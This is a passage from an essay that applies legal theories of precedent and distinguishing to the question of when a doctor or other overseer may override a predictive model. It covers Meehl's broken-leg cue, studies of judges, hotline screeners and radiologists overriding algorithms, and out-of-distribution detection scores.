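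Suppose it does. Let p1 be the fact that the dog is an assistance animal, p2 the leash or cage, and d1 the risk. In the precedent, p1 and p2 favor the passenger (the plaintiff) and d1 favors the airline. The court decided for the passenger on the basis of p1, so the precedent ranks p1 above d1. Let d2 be the fact that the passenger gave no advance notice, which also favors the airline. The table shows what the two precedents require in later cases under the reason model and under Horty's *a fortiori* model, which other writers call the result model.

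| New case | Reason model | A fortiori model |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance dog on a leash, with a risk (p1, p2, d1) | Passenger must win | Passenger must win |
| Assistance dog without a leash, with a risk (p1, d1) | Passenger must win | Court may decide either way |
| Assistance dog on a leash, with a risk and no notice (p1, p2, d1, d2) | Court may decide either way | Court may decide either way |
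| Pet dog on a leash, with a risk (p2, d1) | Airline must win | Airline must win |

In the case without notice, the court can distinguish the assistance-dog precedent by relying on d2, alone or with d1, but not on d1 alone. If it finds for the passenger on p1 instead, p1 will outrank d1 and d2 combined, and the precedent will be stronger than before.

The a fortiori model and the reason model give different results for the assistance dog without a leash. An a fortiori argument says that if something holds in a weaker case, it holds all the more in a stronger one. Under the a fortiori model, a precedent binds a court only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won, meaning it has every factor that favoured the winner and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. The case without a leash lacks p2, so it is weaker for the passenger and the court is free to decide either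 way. Under the reason model, the passenger must win because the earlier court based its decision on p1, which makes p2 unnecessary.

Courts sometimes escape a precedent of this kind by rereading it. A judge could say that the earlier passenger won because her dog was an assistance animal *and* on a leash. Mullins gives a real example from English law. The doctrine of common employment denied workers compensation from their employer if a fellow worker had injured them, but the House of Lords confined the earlier cases to workers engaged in the same activity. Mullins proves that if courts may reread precedents like this without restriction, the reason model collapses into the a fortiori model, and courts' stated reasons no longer constrain anyone. Horty answers that such rereading is disguised overruling. Mullins largely agrees, but treats it as a limited kind of overruling that can be legitimate.

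### Whether courts should distinguish at all

Joseph Raz thought of a precedent as a rule and of distinguishing as a restricted power to amend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also traces to him a further restriction, which allows only the amendments that the earlier court would have made if it had faced the new facts. Frederick Schauer also treats precedents as rules, but with a presumption against distinguishing them. Either restriction would stop the judge who cites the year 2020 from distinguishing the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that neither describes what courts do, because judges often distinguish a case without asking what the earlier court would have thought, and they don't usually begin with a presumption against it.

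On Lamond's view, a precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons in one case, and later courts must treat that decision as correct. A court may distinguish it only if the new fact is a stronger reason against the earlier result than the earlier facts were. If Anna received jewellery and the next recipient receives land, the court has to ask whether land raises any special considerations. If it doesn't, the court must follow the precedent, even if it thinks Anna should have won. Critics such as Larry Alexander doubt that judges can usually make such comparisons.

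McBride (2018) argues in *No Reasons* that the core of Lamond's account gives the same results as Raz's, with more contestable assumptions. Horty proved a related result in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, that two apparently different models of precedent are equivalent. He still prefers to think of courts as building a shared ranking of reasons case by case, rather than writing and amending rules.

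Alexander and his co-author Emily Sherwin would abolish distinguishing and have courts either apply the earlier rule or, if they have the authority, overrule it. In *Judges as Rulemakers* (2004), they concede that if judges reasoned flawlessly, earlier decisions should get only the weight they would have in ordinary moral reasoning. But judges make mistakes, and Alexander and Sherwin argue that they will make fewer if they treat earlier rules as authoritative. They accept that this makes the law slow to change. They also think the formal limits on distinguishing are an illusion, because a judge can word almost any change to satisfy them. The ruling about 2020 supports this point.

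Critics of reasoning from similarity also argue that a judge who calls two cases similar either relies on intuition or deduces the similarity from a principle. If she relies on intuition, the precedent doesn't constrain her in any way that others can check. If she deduces it, the principle decides the case and the precedent adds nothing to the decision.

Rigoni (2014), in *Legal Rules, Legal Reasoning, and Nonmonotonic Logic*, replies with an example from nuisance law. Suppose that danger to neighbouring children is what matters, and that adult bookshops and adult video shops pose the same danger. Judges should then treat the two kinds of shop alike, but this doesn't establish whether either is a nuisance. If an earlier court decided that a bookshop was a nuisance, the principle and the precedent together settle the video shop's case, though neither would be enough alone. Rigoni compares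 intuition to a baseball player's trained ability to catch a fly ball, which is a skill even if the player can't explain it. He adds that people need the same kind of skill to interpret a rule, for instance to decide whether "bookstores" includes adult bookstores.

The example of the two shops answers the argument about principles. The comparison with baseball is less decisive, because it shows only that people who follow rules also depend on judgement, not whose judgement is better.

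A ban on distinguishing reduces errors only if judges would distinguish wrongly more often than rightly. Suppose judges would distinguish 100 cases under the present practice, and the earlier rule would give the wrong result in 60 of them. A ban would then prevent 40 mistakes and cause 60. Schauer points out that precedent makes a difference mainly when a judge would otherwise have decided differently, as when parents give a younger child the same privileges her older sibling had at that age, although they think she is less responsible. Stevens (2016) concludes that such decisions can't be defended individually as the best available. Their defenders have to show that the practice as a whole is worth having, and they usually appeal to fairness, predictability and the time it saves.

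### An argument about a model's record

The practice of distinguishing suggests an argument about when an overseer may set aside a model's record.

1. A record supports relying on a model in a new case only if the case is relevantly similar to those in the record.
2. Which similarities are relevant depends on what explains the model's past success.
3. A difference therefore counts only if it gives a reason to think that the explanation fails in the new case.
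4. An overseer who sets the record aside because of a difference must be willing to do so for every case that has it, including past ones.

An overseer may set aside the record of past cases if she can name a difference that undermines the explanation and that she would apply consistently. A difference that fails either test is no reason to distrust the model.

The first premise is the ordinary idea behind reference classes. Because of the second, the argument works only if we know something about how the model succeeds. The readmission model presumably succeeds because its six facts are good indicators of how ill and frail a person is. They would be equally good indicators for patients who leave on a Tuesday, so the day of discharge is not a relevant difference. A faulty blood analyser that reports haemoglobin too low is a relevant difference, even though the fault has nothing to do with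 the patient's health.

The need to be consistent constrains an overseer in some of the ways that an earlier result constrains a court. Before the hospital followed up patients over 90, Patient B's age was a fair reason to doubt her label. A doctor who still cited it afterwards would also have to doubt the labels of everyone in the follow-up, even though the model did almost as well with them as with younger patients. Her age no longer distinguishes her from them, just as good faith could not distinguish Beth from Anna. The overseer does need more than one past success, since one could be luck, whereas a court has to treat even a single precedent as correct.

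A doctor who overrides a low-risk label because the patient "looks frail" faces the same test. If frailty is her reason, she should doubt the label for every patient who looks frail to her. The hospital can ask her to record these patients and check whether the model does worse with them.

### Patient C

Suppose the model labels Patient C, the man with the recent heart transplant, low risk. Its formula reflects what a chest infection, a five-day stay and one earlier admission usually mean for people with working immune systems. His drugs suppress his immune system, which is a reason to think the formula doesn't hold for him. The doctor would say the same of anyone else with an infection who took those drugs, so she may set the model's record aside.

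She still has to decide how broadly to describe the difference, as in the ginger beer case. Patient C can be described as someone who has had a heart transplant, an organ transplant or a recent major operation, or as someone who takes immunosuppressants. If the heart transplant is what matters, she can still trust the model with a kidney recipient who has pneumonia, but if the drugs are what matters, she can't, and she should also worry about someone who takes them for severe arthritis. She could then treat a cornea recipient who needs only eye drops as an ordinary patient. Her reason for distrusting the label concerns the drugs rather than the heart, so she should describe the difference as taking immunosuppressants.

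Under the a fortiori model, the direction of a difference matters. The transplant makes Patient C more likely to return than other patients with the same six facts. If he had been labelled *high* risk, the transplant would have supported that label, and she would have had no reason to reject it on that account. A difference can show that a probability is wrong without showing that the decision based on it is wrong. This only works if she knows whether the difference raises or lowers the risk, which is clear for immune suppression and an infection but often isn't for a rare disease.

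She also has to be careful about facts that are absent from the notes. Mullins discusses a court that doesn't know whether an animal was on a leash. To conclude that it wasn't, the court has to assume that anything missing from the evidence is false, and he thinks this assumption is reasonable for some factors but not others. Many hospitals would record a transplant reliably enough for a doctor to assume that a patient hasn't had one if the notes don't mention it. She can conclude much less if the notes don't mention whether he has anyone to look after him at home.

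### Authority and evidence

One objection is that courts and doctors are in different positions. A precedent has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls practical authority. It is part of the law because a court decided it, and common-law courts have to follow it even if the decision was wrong. A model's record can have only theoretical authority, meaning that it is a reason to believe something. A doctor who treats the next patient differently isn't being unfair to the last one, so she has no duty to follow past cases or distinguish them. She should make the best estimate she can from everything she knows.

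Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, reject the idea that software with a good record of predicting judges' decisions gives the "normal" decision, from which a judge should depart only in special circumstances. They reject it because the judge knows far more about the case than the program's prediction, and she should use what she knows. They compare the program's accuracy to the share of red balls in an urn. If 80% of the balls are red, but you learn that the red ones were put in first and the blue ones on top, without shaking the urn, you should no longer expect the top ball to be red.

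They also imagine a program that is always right about clear cases and often wrong about hard ones, but gives no sign of which is which. The judge has to think a case through to find out whether it is clear, and after that she can ignore the prediction.

The objection is right that a record doesn't bind anyone. An overseer can therefore give it less weight, whereas a court must either follow a precedent or discard it. For example, if a patient takes a low dose of a mild immunosuppressant, the overseer might keep using the label but ask the nurse to call.

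But making the doctor name a difference can be justified without appealing to authority. Alexander and Sherwin defend firm rules because judges make mistakes, and doctors make mistakes too. Experiments suggest that people find too many exceptions to accurate models. If so, requiring doctors to name a relevant difference could reduce errors overall, even though it would sometimes lead a doctor to accept a wrong label. A hospital could test this by comparing wards with and without the requirement.

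Bex and Prakken themselves distinguish medicine from law. A doctor and a program that look for skin cancer perform the same task, and a laboratory can check both diagnoses by examining the cells. A program that predicts judgments performs a different task from the judge, and correctly predicting a legally mistaken decision counts as a success. Readmission is closer to the cancer example, since the patient either comes back or doesn't. Their argument about clear and hard cases is also weaker on a ward, because the doctor can find the transplant in the notes in a minute, which is much easier than working out whether Patient C will return.

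### Success for reasons nobody would accept

The argument also assumes that an overseer can recognise what explains a model's success, but often she can't. Bex and Prakken describe a program that correctly predicted 70% of the decisions of the US Supreme Court from facts such as the kind of case, its date and which lower court had heard it, none of which concerns the merits. Other programs use combinations of words in the text to predict, with about 75 to 80% accuracy, whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. They can miss a small difference in wording that matters a great deal in law.

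A lawyer overseeing the Supreme Court program might misjudge which differences are relevant, because she would look for what matters to judges, and the program's success depends on something else. She might distrust a prediction because the case raises a novel legal argument, although the program never used legal arguments and may do equally well without them. She might also trust a prediction because the legal question is routine, without noticing that the case came from a newly created lower court that was not in the program's data.

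The premises still hold, because they make relevance depend on what actually explains the model's success rather than on what people find important. But the argument becomes much harder to use. If the developers can show what the success depends on, an overseer can proceed roughly as in the reason model and disregard differences that don't affect those factors. If they can't, her situation is closer to the a fortiori model. She has good grounds for reliance only if the new case is at least as easy as past successes in every respect that might matter, and she may not be able to list those respects.

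Patient C is an easier case because the doctor knows exactly which six facts the model receives. The formula must give him the same label as a man with the same six facts and no transplant. If the two men's risks are very different, that label can't be accurate for both. The doctor can work this out without understanding the formula. She couldn't if the model read the full clinical notes, because they might mention the transplant and she wouldn't know whether the model had used that information properly. The reasoning also doesn't help with differences that look trivial to her but affect the model, such as a new template for the notes.

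### Explaining outputs with precedents

Some researchers in AI and law apply theories of precedent to the software itself. Training cases resemble case law, since each has a result and facts that favour one outcome or the other. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) represents reasoning from precedent as a classifier (a function from facts to outcomes), so methods for explaining classifiers can also explain why past cases favour a result. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) argues that formal methods of this kind are needed to verify the robustness of programs that predict legal decisions.

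Many of these theories assume that past cases are consistent, but real data often are not. Suppose a 70-year-old man with three earlier hospital stays remained at home after discharge, while a 60-year-old man with one earlier stay was readmitted, and they were otherwise alike. This breaks the a fortiori rule, because the patient with the lower risk had the worse outcome. For a 65-year-old man with two earlier stays, the rule then implies both that he will stay at home, because he is at lower risk than the first man, and that he will be readmitted, because he is at higher risk than the second. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes the same conflict between legal precedents. Courts can often resolve it by preferring the higher court or the later decision, and *When Precedents Clash* formalises a principle of that sort. Patients have no such hierarchy,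 and because readmission is so uncertain, the record will contain many conflicts.

The model's own labels are a more suitable set of precedents. If the formula always raises the estimated risk with age, earlier stays and so on, its labels can't conflict in this way. The explanation then shows why the model gave a label, but is little evidence of whether the label is correct. Someone also has to know whether each factor raises or lowers the risk. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* leaves extracting this from the cases themselves to future work, along with how the factors interact. Choosing which past case to cite is a separate problem, and *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) is about software that learns which cases are relevant.

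An explanation of this kind could help with Patient C. Suppose the model labels him low risk and cites a 63-year-old man who also had a chest infection, stayed for six days, had two earlier admissions and had slightly lower haemoglobin. The model also labelled that man low risk, and he did not come back. Since the earlier patient was at least as high a risk on all six facts, the comparison supports the label. But the doctor can now compare the two patients herself, and if she opens the earlier patient's notes, she will find that he had never had a transplant.

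## Decisive facts the model does not record

The doctor could set aside Patient C's label because one line in his notes mentioned a transplant, which the model has no field for. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of such a fact in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A table of past behaviour shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should put the chance that he will go near zero. Psychologists now use "broken-leg cue" to mean a rare, decisive fact about a case that the model does not take into account.

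### What makes a broken leg a good reason

A broken leg is a good reason to ignore the table because it is rare, clearly established, almost certain to keep someone at home, and missing from the table. Meehl made similar points in a 1957 article. A doctor can confirm the break, and its effect is easy to predict without a theory of personality, whatever the person's age or temperament.

A decisive fact also has to be rare. Glotz misses one Friday in ten, so anything that always keeps him at home can happen at most that often. Suppose he is tired on half of all Fridays. Even if he never misses a film when he is rested, he must go on 80% of the tired Fridays to reach 90% overall. An observer who notices that he looks tired learns little about whether he will go, because the table already averages over tired Fridays.

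Patient C's transplant is rare and documented in his notes, but it is not among the model's six inputs. Its effect is less certain than a broken leg's, since many transplant patients with a chest infection recover at home. Suppose 15% of patients with the same six inputs return within 30 days, and the transplant triples the odds. His chance of returning is then about 35%, so the doctor still can't predict that he will come back.

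But she only has to decide whether he gets a nurse's visit. If a missed return is three times as bad as a wasted visit, a visit is worthwhile whenever the chance of a return is above 25%. The transplant moves his chance across that threshold, so it can settle whether he should get a visit even though it doesn't settle whether he will return.

"He seems unmotivated" is a much weaker cue. A second doctor might disagree, and if the first doctor thinks half her patients are unmotivated, the cue can at most double the 15% chance of a return, even if none of her other patients return. The model's estimate may already partly reflect this cue, because patients who neglect their treatment tend to have had more hospital stays in the past year. If the cue's remaining effect is to raise the odds by a third, the chance of a return is about 19%, too low to change the decision.

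### Why formulas usually win

Meehl's book is better known for defending formulas. It compares clinical prediction, which is an expert's informal judgment, with statistical prediction, which applies a fixed rule based on past frequencies. Meehl asked which is more accurate when both use the same data to choose among a few possible outcomes, and concluded that the statistical rule is never worse.

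*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews a century of evidence on how well simple formulas predict outcomes. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners in Illinois on 21 facts, such as whether they had held a job, giving one point for each favourable answer. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one offended again after release. Of the 25 with fewer than five points, 19 did. A review published in 2000 covered 136 comparisons of formulas with clinicians. Formulas did better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were close in 48%, and clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%.

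Recht argues that statistical rules win almost by definition, because of how people keep score. Suppose everyone with the same recorded facts x has to get the same prediction, p. If S(p, y) is the score for predicting p when the outcome is y, the average score over N people is

Σ (n/N) × [q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)],

where the sum runs over every combination of facts, n is the number of people with that combination, and q is the share of them who have the outcome. The best prediction for each combination depends only on q and the scoring rule. If the score is the squared error, (p − y)², the best prediction is q itself. So once people agree to judge predictions by their average score, the ideal predictor is a table of frequencies. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure fixes the best procedure.

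The derivation is sound, but it assumes that two Fridays that look identical in the table get the same prediction. It doesn't apply to someone who knows about the leg, because she can give them different predictions. The derivation also uses the true frequencies, which nobody knows until the outcomes have been observed. Recht points out that frequencies go out of date, and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they become ineffective within years.

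Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice a decisive fact the actuarial table leaves out, such as a broken leg, but he wrote that we have to study how often they are right when they say a case is different. If their guesses do worse than the table, we should ignore them.

Over 100 Fridays, the table's constant 90% forecast for Glotz has a squared error of 0.01 on each of the 90 visits and 0.81 on each of the ten absences, for an average of 0.09. An observer who changes the forecast to zero on the one Friday when he has a broken leg reduces the total error by 0.81, which lowers the average to about 0.082. If she also changes it to zero on a Friday when he is only limping, and he goes anyway, she adds 0.99, and her total error is then higher than the table's. To improve on the table, she has to be right in more than 55% of the cases she treats as exceptions.

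An average score therefore leaves room for broken legs, but they raise it only slightly, and false alarms lower it a lot. Recht also objects to what the score omits. The people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average, and doctors and judges often consider benefits that nobody has recorded. Adjusting the score can fix part of this, for instance by counting a missed return as three wasted visits. But a doctor may agree entirely that a dying patient is high-risk and still discharge him because he wants to be at home. A score for predictions can't show whether her decision was right.

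### Too many broken legs

In 1989, the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in *Science* that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, and that more of their changes are wrong than right. The psychologists thought clinicians might beat the formula if they overrode it more sparingly, but nobody had tested this properly.

Overriding a yes-or-no label means switching to the other answer, so it improves accuracy only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases the doctor picks. The readmission model is wrong in 20% of cases, so if she switched 100 labels at random, she would correct about 20 and spoil about 80. To improve accuracy, her reason for overriding has to be more than four times as common among patients the model gets wrong as among those it gets right. The reason has to be stronger when the model is more accurate. For the intensive-care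 model, which is wrong in 8% of cases, it has to be more than eleven times as common.

Bail decisions provide a large test of human overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or facing a new arrest before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of all cases, and in 54% of the cases where it recommended detention.

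A stricter judge may see less misconduct simply because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe this directly, because some of those defendants stayed in jail. But judges worked rotating shifts, so chance largely determined which judge got which case, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers used the trend across judges to estimate the misconduct rates they could not observe.

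They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. The second figure is rough, with a standard error of 14 points. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had about as much experience, though fewer of them were former police officers. They also used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. To find out whether other information made the difference, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from those inputs alone. The weaker judges' actual decisions were worse than the predicted ones, but the better judges' were better, so the other information they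 used probably helped.

Some of the written case information misled the weaker judges. They were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither was a strong sign of risk. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After a case in which the defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed. In a survey of 28 judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to race.

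These contrasts are only suggestive. The estimates for individual judges are noisy, and the "better" group includes every judge with more than about a one-in-ten chance of beating the algorithm. The judges also had little opportunity to discover decisive facts that the algorithm did not record. They usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and the defendant appeared by video.

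Public pressure doesn't seem to help. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct changed little.

Similarly, a 2018 study of hiring found that managers who often overruled a test ended up with worse recruits. But a 2022 study found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less than other patients do. Angelova and colleagues, who cite both studies, suggest that the difference may be because doctors know more.

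### When the displayed score is wrong

Screeners at a child-welfare hotline did much better than the judges in one respect. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect need an investigation, and since August 2016 those in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call. For a time, a software fault made some database queries return zero, so the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions, using data on 11,802 calls from before and after the county adopted the tool.

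Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the screeners ordered an investigation for almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. Of the families they visited in that band, social workers then opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. So the extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile.

The screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high. A very high risk score triggered an investigation unless a supervisor agreed to skip it. They investigated 66% of all calls flagged for a very high score, and 57% of those flagged in error.

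They could correct for the fault without noticing it, because they had heard the call and could look up the correct records, including family history that the tool had read as zero. They had also learned the job before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

In Sosa's terms, the fault was in the tool's shape (its condition at the time) rather than its seat (its underlying ability). But for the screener, a fact lost through such a fault is much like one the formula never included, and either can justify an override.

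This result is compatible with the finding about judges. The hotline study covers calls where something had gone wrong with the score, and people often made up for the error. It doesn't show how often screeners departed from a correct score and made things worse. The study of judges counts good and bad overrides together, so a judge could catch every real broken leg and still do worse than the algorithm because she imagined many others. The two studies also use different standards. In the hotline study, the "correct" score is the one the tool should have displayed, which may still have been wrong about the child.

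### Combining a private fact with a prediction

An overseer can have a useful fact and still combine it badly with the model's output. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists also saw an AI system's estimates, the patient's history, both or neither. The AI used only the X-ray. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can change what an image means. A cloudy patch on the lung may be pus from pneumonia, but blood from a cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough.

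The history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, measured against the pooled opinion of five specialists. Those specialists had also seen the history, which may have favoured radiologists who had it. The AI's estimates did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them and they moved their estimates towards it. Its estimates improved their accuracy when it was confident that a disease was absent, and reduced their accuracy when its estimate was in the middle of the range.

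To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people update their beliefs:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate) + d × log(odds from the person's own reading).

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the AI's estimate would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. An ideal reasoner gives both terms a weight of 1 and calculates the likelihood ratio given what she has already seen. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight (b was smaller than d) and treated its estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image.

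Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and the radiologist and the AI each raise that to 80% after seeing the same shadow. If she treats the two estimates as independent, she multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 and gets 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the AI's estimate reflects only the shadow she has already taken into account, the probability is still 80%. The doctor who thinks a patient is unmotivated makes the same mistake if her impression comes from his many earlier stays, which the readmission model has already counted. A transplant is much safer to add, because none of the six facts indicates it.

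Later work supports both parts of this account. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the benefit of AI advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people gave the AI too little weight mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, and less because they distrusted the AI.

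After both experiments, the researchers suggested dividing the cases between AI and people. Agarwal and colleagues would give most cases to the AI alone or a radiologist alone, because the radiologists were so bad at combining the AI's predictions with their own judgment. Agarwal and Moehring would automate the cases where the AI is confident and send the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. That may be best on average, but a rule based on the AI's confidence can't catch a broken leg. The transplant doesn't change the readmission model's confidence about Patient C, so if the hospital automated the model's confident predictions, nobody would open his notes.

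Training people to combine information better is another option. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked people online to forecast demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. The participants tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm's about the same weight whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. This raised their prediction error by 20 to 61%.

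A shopkeeper who always averages her own forecast with an algorithm's would rely on the algorithm too much when she knows a decisive fact it lacks, and too little when she doesn't. Suppose the algorithm forecasts 100 sales for the week, but she knows that a festival next door will bring the total to 200. She averages the two and orders 150, which is 50 too few. In an ordinary week, when the algorithm's forecast of 100 is right, she might guess 130 and order 115, which is 15 too many.

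Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced the error by 25% when they told participants which features the algorithm used. In another experiment, they reduced it by 34% when they steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. Using this approach, the shopkeeper would start at the forecast of 100, add the festival's expected effect, and leave the forecast unchanged in an ordinary week.

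The ward doctor can do the same. If she forms her own view of Patient C's risk and compares it with the label, she will probably count his age and his infection a second time. She should start from the risk for patients with his six facts and ask how much the transplant changes it. To do this, she needs to know which six facts the model uses, and she needs a probability from it rather than just "low risk".

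### Which overrides to allow

An overseer has good grounds to override the model because of an unrecorded fact if she can verify the fact, knows that the model has not used it even indirectly, and has independent evidence that its effect is large enough to change the decision. If she knows that the fact matters but can't say how much, or in which direction, she has a reason to defer the case to someone who can, such as a transplant physician. The hotline and radiology studies show that people can use such facts, but the study of judges shows that most judges, left to themselves, also act on much weaker ones.

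None of these studies looks separately at overrides that meet all of these conditions, so the claim that such overrides would beat a good model rests partly on cases like Glotz's, where the answer is obvious. Meehl's remedy was to check how often the exceptions are right, but that is difficult when the facts are rare. A doctor who sees two transplant patients a year would need decades to build a useful record of her overrides for them.

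The hospital could instead group overrides by the kind of reason given. Doctors would record their reason before anyone knew the outcome, and the hospital would compare overrides based on a documented fact with those based on an impression. This grouping is also a choice of reference class, and a broad one, since a transplant and a recent cancer diagnosis have little in common medically. But the comparison would test whether doctors can recognise a broken leg, which Dawes and his colleagues doubted.

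The outcomes would still need careful handling, because the visits can change them. If a nurse visits Patient C and catches his infection early, he stays at home, and the original low-risk label looks correct. The doctor's overrides will therefore look worse as the visits do more good. The hotline study partly avoided this problem by using what social workers found when they visited the family. A hospital could likewise ask its nurses to record whether they found something that needed treatment.

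## How software flags unfamiliar inputs

Doctors don't have time to search every patient's notes for a decisive fact, so it would help if software could pick out the cases that deserve a closer look. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input x a score s(x) for how unfamiliar it is, and flags x if s(x) is above a threshold t.

The simplest detectors check ranges. The readmission model's training data cover ages 18 to 90, so a rule that flags any other age would catch Patient B, who is 97, and the six-year-old. (Chemical regulators apply similar limits to models that predict whether a substance is toxic.) But a range check misses odd combinations of ordinary values, and it is useless for photographs, since the pixels in almost any picture have ordinary brightness. Engineers have devised scores that use all the inputs together, often using a classifier, which is a model that sorts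 inputs into classes.

To choose t, they can score familiar cases that they kept out of training and pick the value that 5% of them exceed. This requires no unfamiliar cases, which helps because nobody knows in advance what those will be like. The detector will then flag about 5% of familiar cases, but this method doesn't control how many unfamiliar ones it catches.

### Confidence, distance and density

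A common score uses the classifier's highest class probability. The classifier computes a number z for each class and converts these numbers into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all the classes. The score is one minus the largest probability. If a network that tells cats from dogs computes 4 for cat and 1 for dog, the largest probability is 95% and the score is 0.05. If it computes 2 and 1.8, the largest probability is 55% and the score is 0.45, so a detector with a threshold of 0.3 flags the picture.

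This score measures doubt about the label, not unfamiliarity with the input. A patient with a 50% chance of readmission gets the highest possible score from a two-label model, even if the training data contain thousands of patients like him. Some models also become more confident as their inputs become more extreme. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, trained networks to predict deaths in intensive care, then corrupted patients' records by multiplying one measurement by 1,000. With one simple network, the highest-probability score ranked a corrupted record as more unfamiliar than a genuine one only 14% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

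On the same network, a score based on distance got the order right 89% of the time. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, which takes account of how measurements vary together. Haemoglobin and the share of red cells in the blood, for example, usually rise and fall together. Suppose we express each as x or y standard deviations from its average, and their correlation is r. The squared distance from the average patient is

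d² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²).

If r = 0.9, a patient who is two standard deviations above average on both measurements has d² = (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19, or about 4.2, and a distance of about 2. A patient who is two above on one and two below on the other has d² = (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80, and a distance of about 9. None of these measurements is unusual by itself, since about one patient in 20 is at least that far from average. If the measurements follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 12% of patients are at least as far out as the first patient, and almost none are as far out as the second. The laboratory should probably check the second patient's blood sample.

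With images, engineers usually apply the distance to the network's internal features instead of its inputs. The second-to-last layer turns each image into a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, from which the last layer works out the class. Let h(x) be this list for image x, μ_c the average list for training images of class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together within classes. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

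s(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Software can also estimate the density p(x), which is how closely familiar cases cluster around an input x, and flag inputs where the density is low. If the familiar cases form a single bell-shaped cloud, this ranks inputs exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does. Generative models, which learn to produce new examples like the training data, can estimate the density of more complicated data.

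Li and colleagues object that density alone is not enough to detect unfamiliar inputs. How likely an input x is to be unfamiliar also depends on how common x is among unfamiliar cases, so the detector should use the ratio p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x). In their example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A detector that uses the correct density flags values far from 0 in either direction, and scores a random unfamiliar value above a random familiar one about 86% of the time. With a badly wrong density centred far below 0, the detector flags only high values, and the figure rises to 92%. The wrong density does better because the unfamiliar values happen to be high, which nobody could have known from the familiar ones.

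Density also depends on the scale of measurement. If hospital stays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of five days, the density is highest for stays close to zero. If we record the logarithm of each stay instead, the density is highest at five days. Changing the scale therefore changes which patient counts as the most typical.

### How many flags are real

The percentages above are AUROCs, or areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which researchers usually use to summarise a detector's performance. An AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar case gets a higher score than a random familiar one, counting ties as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

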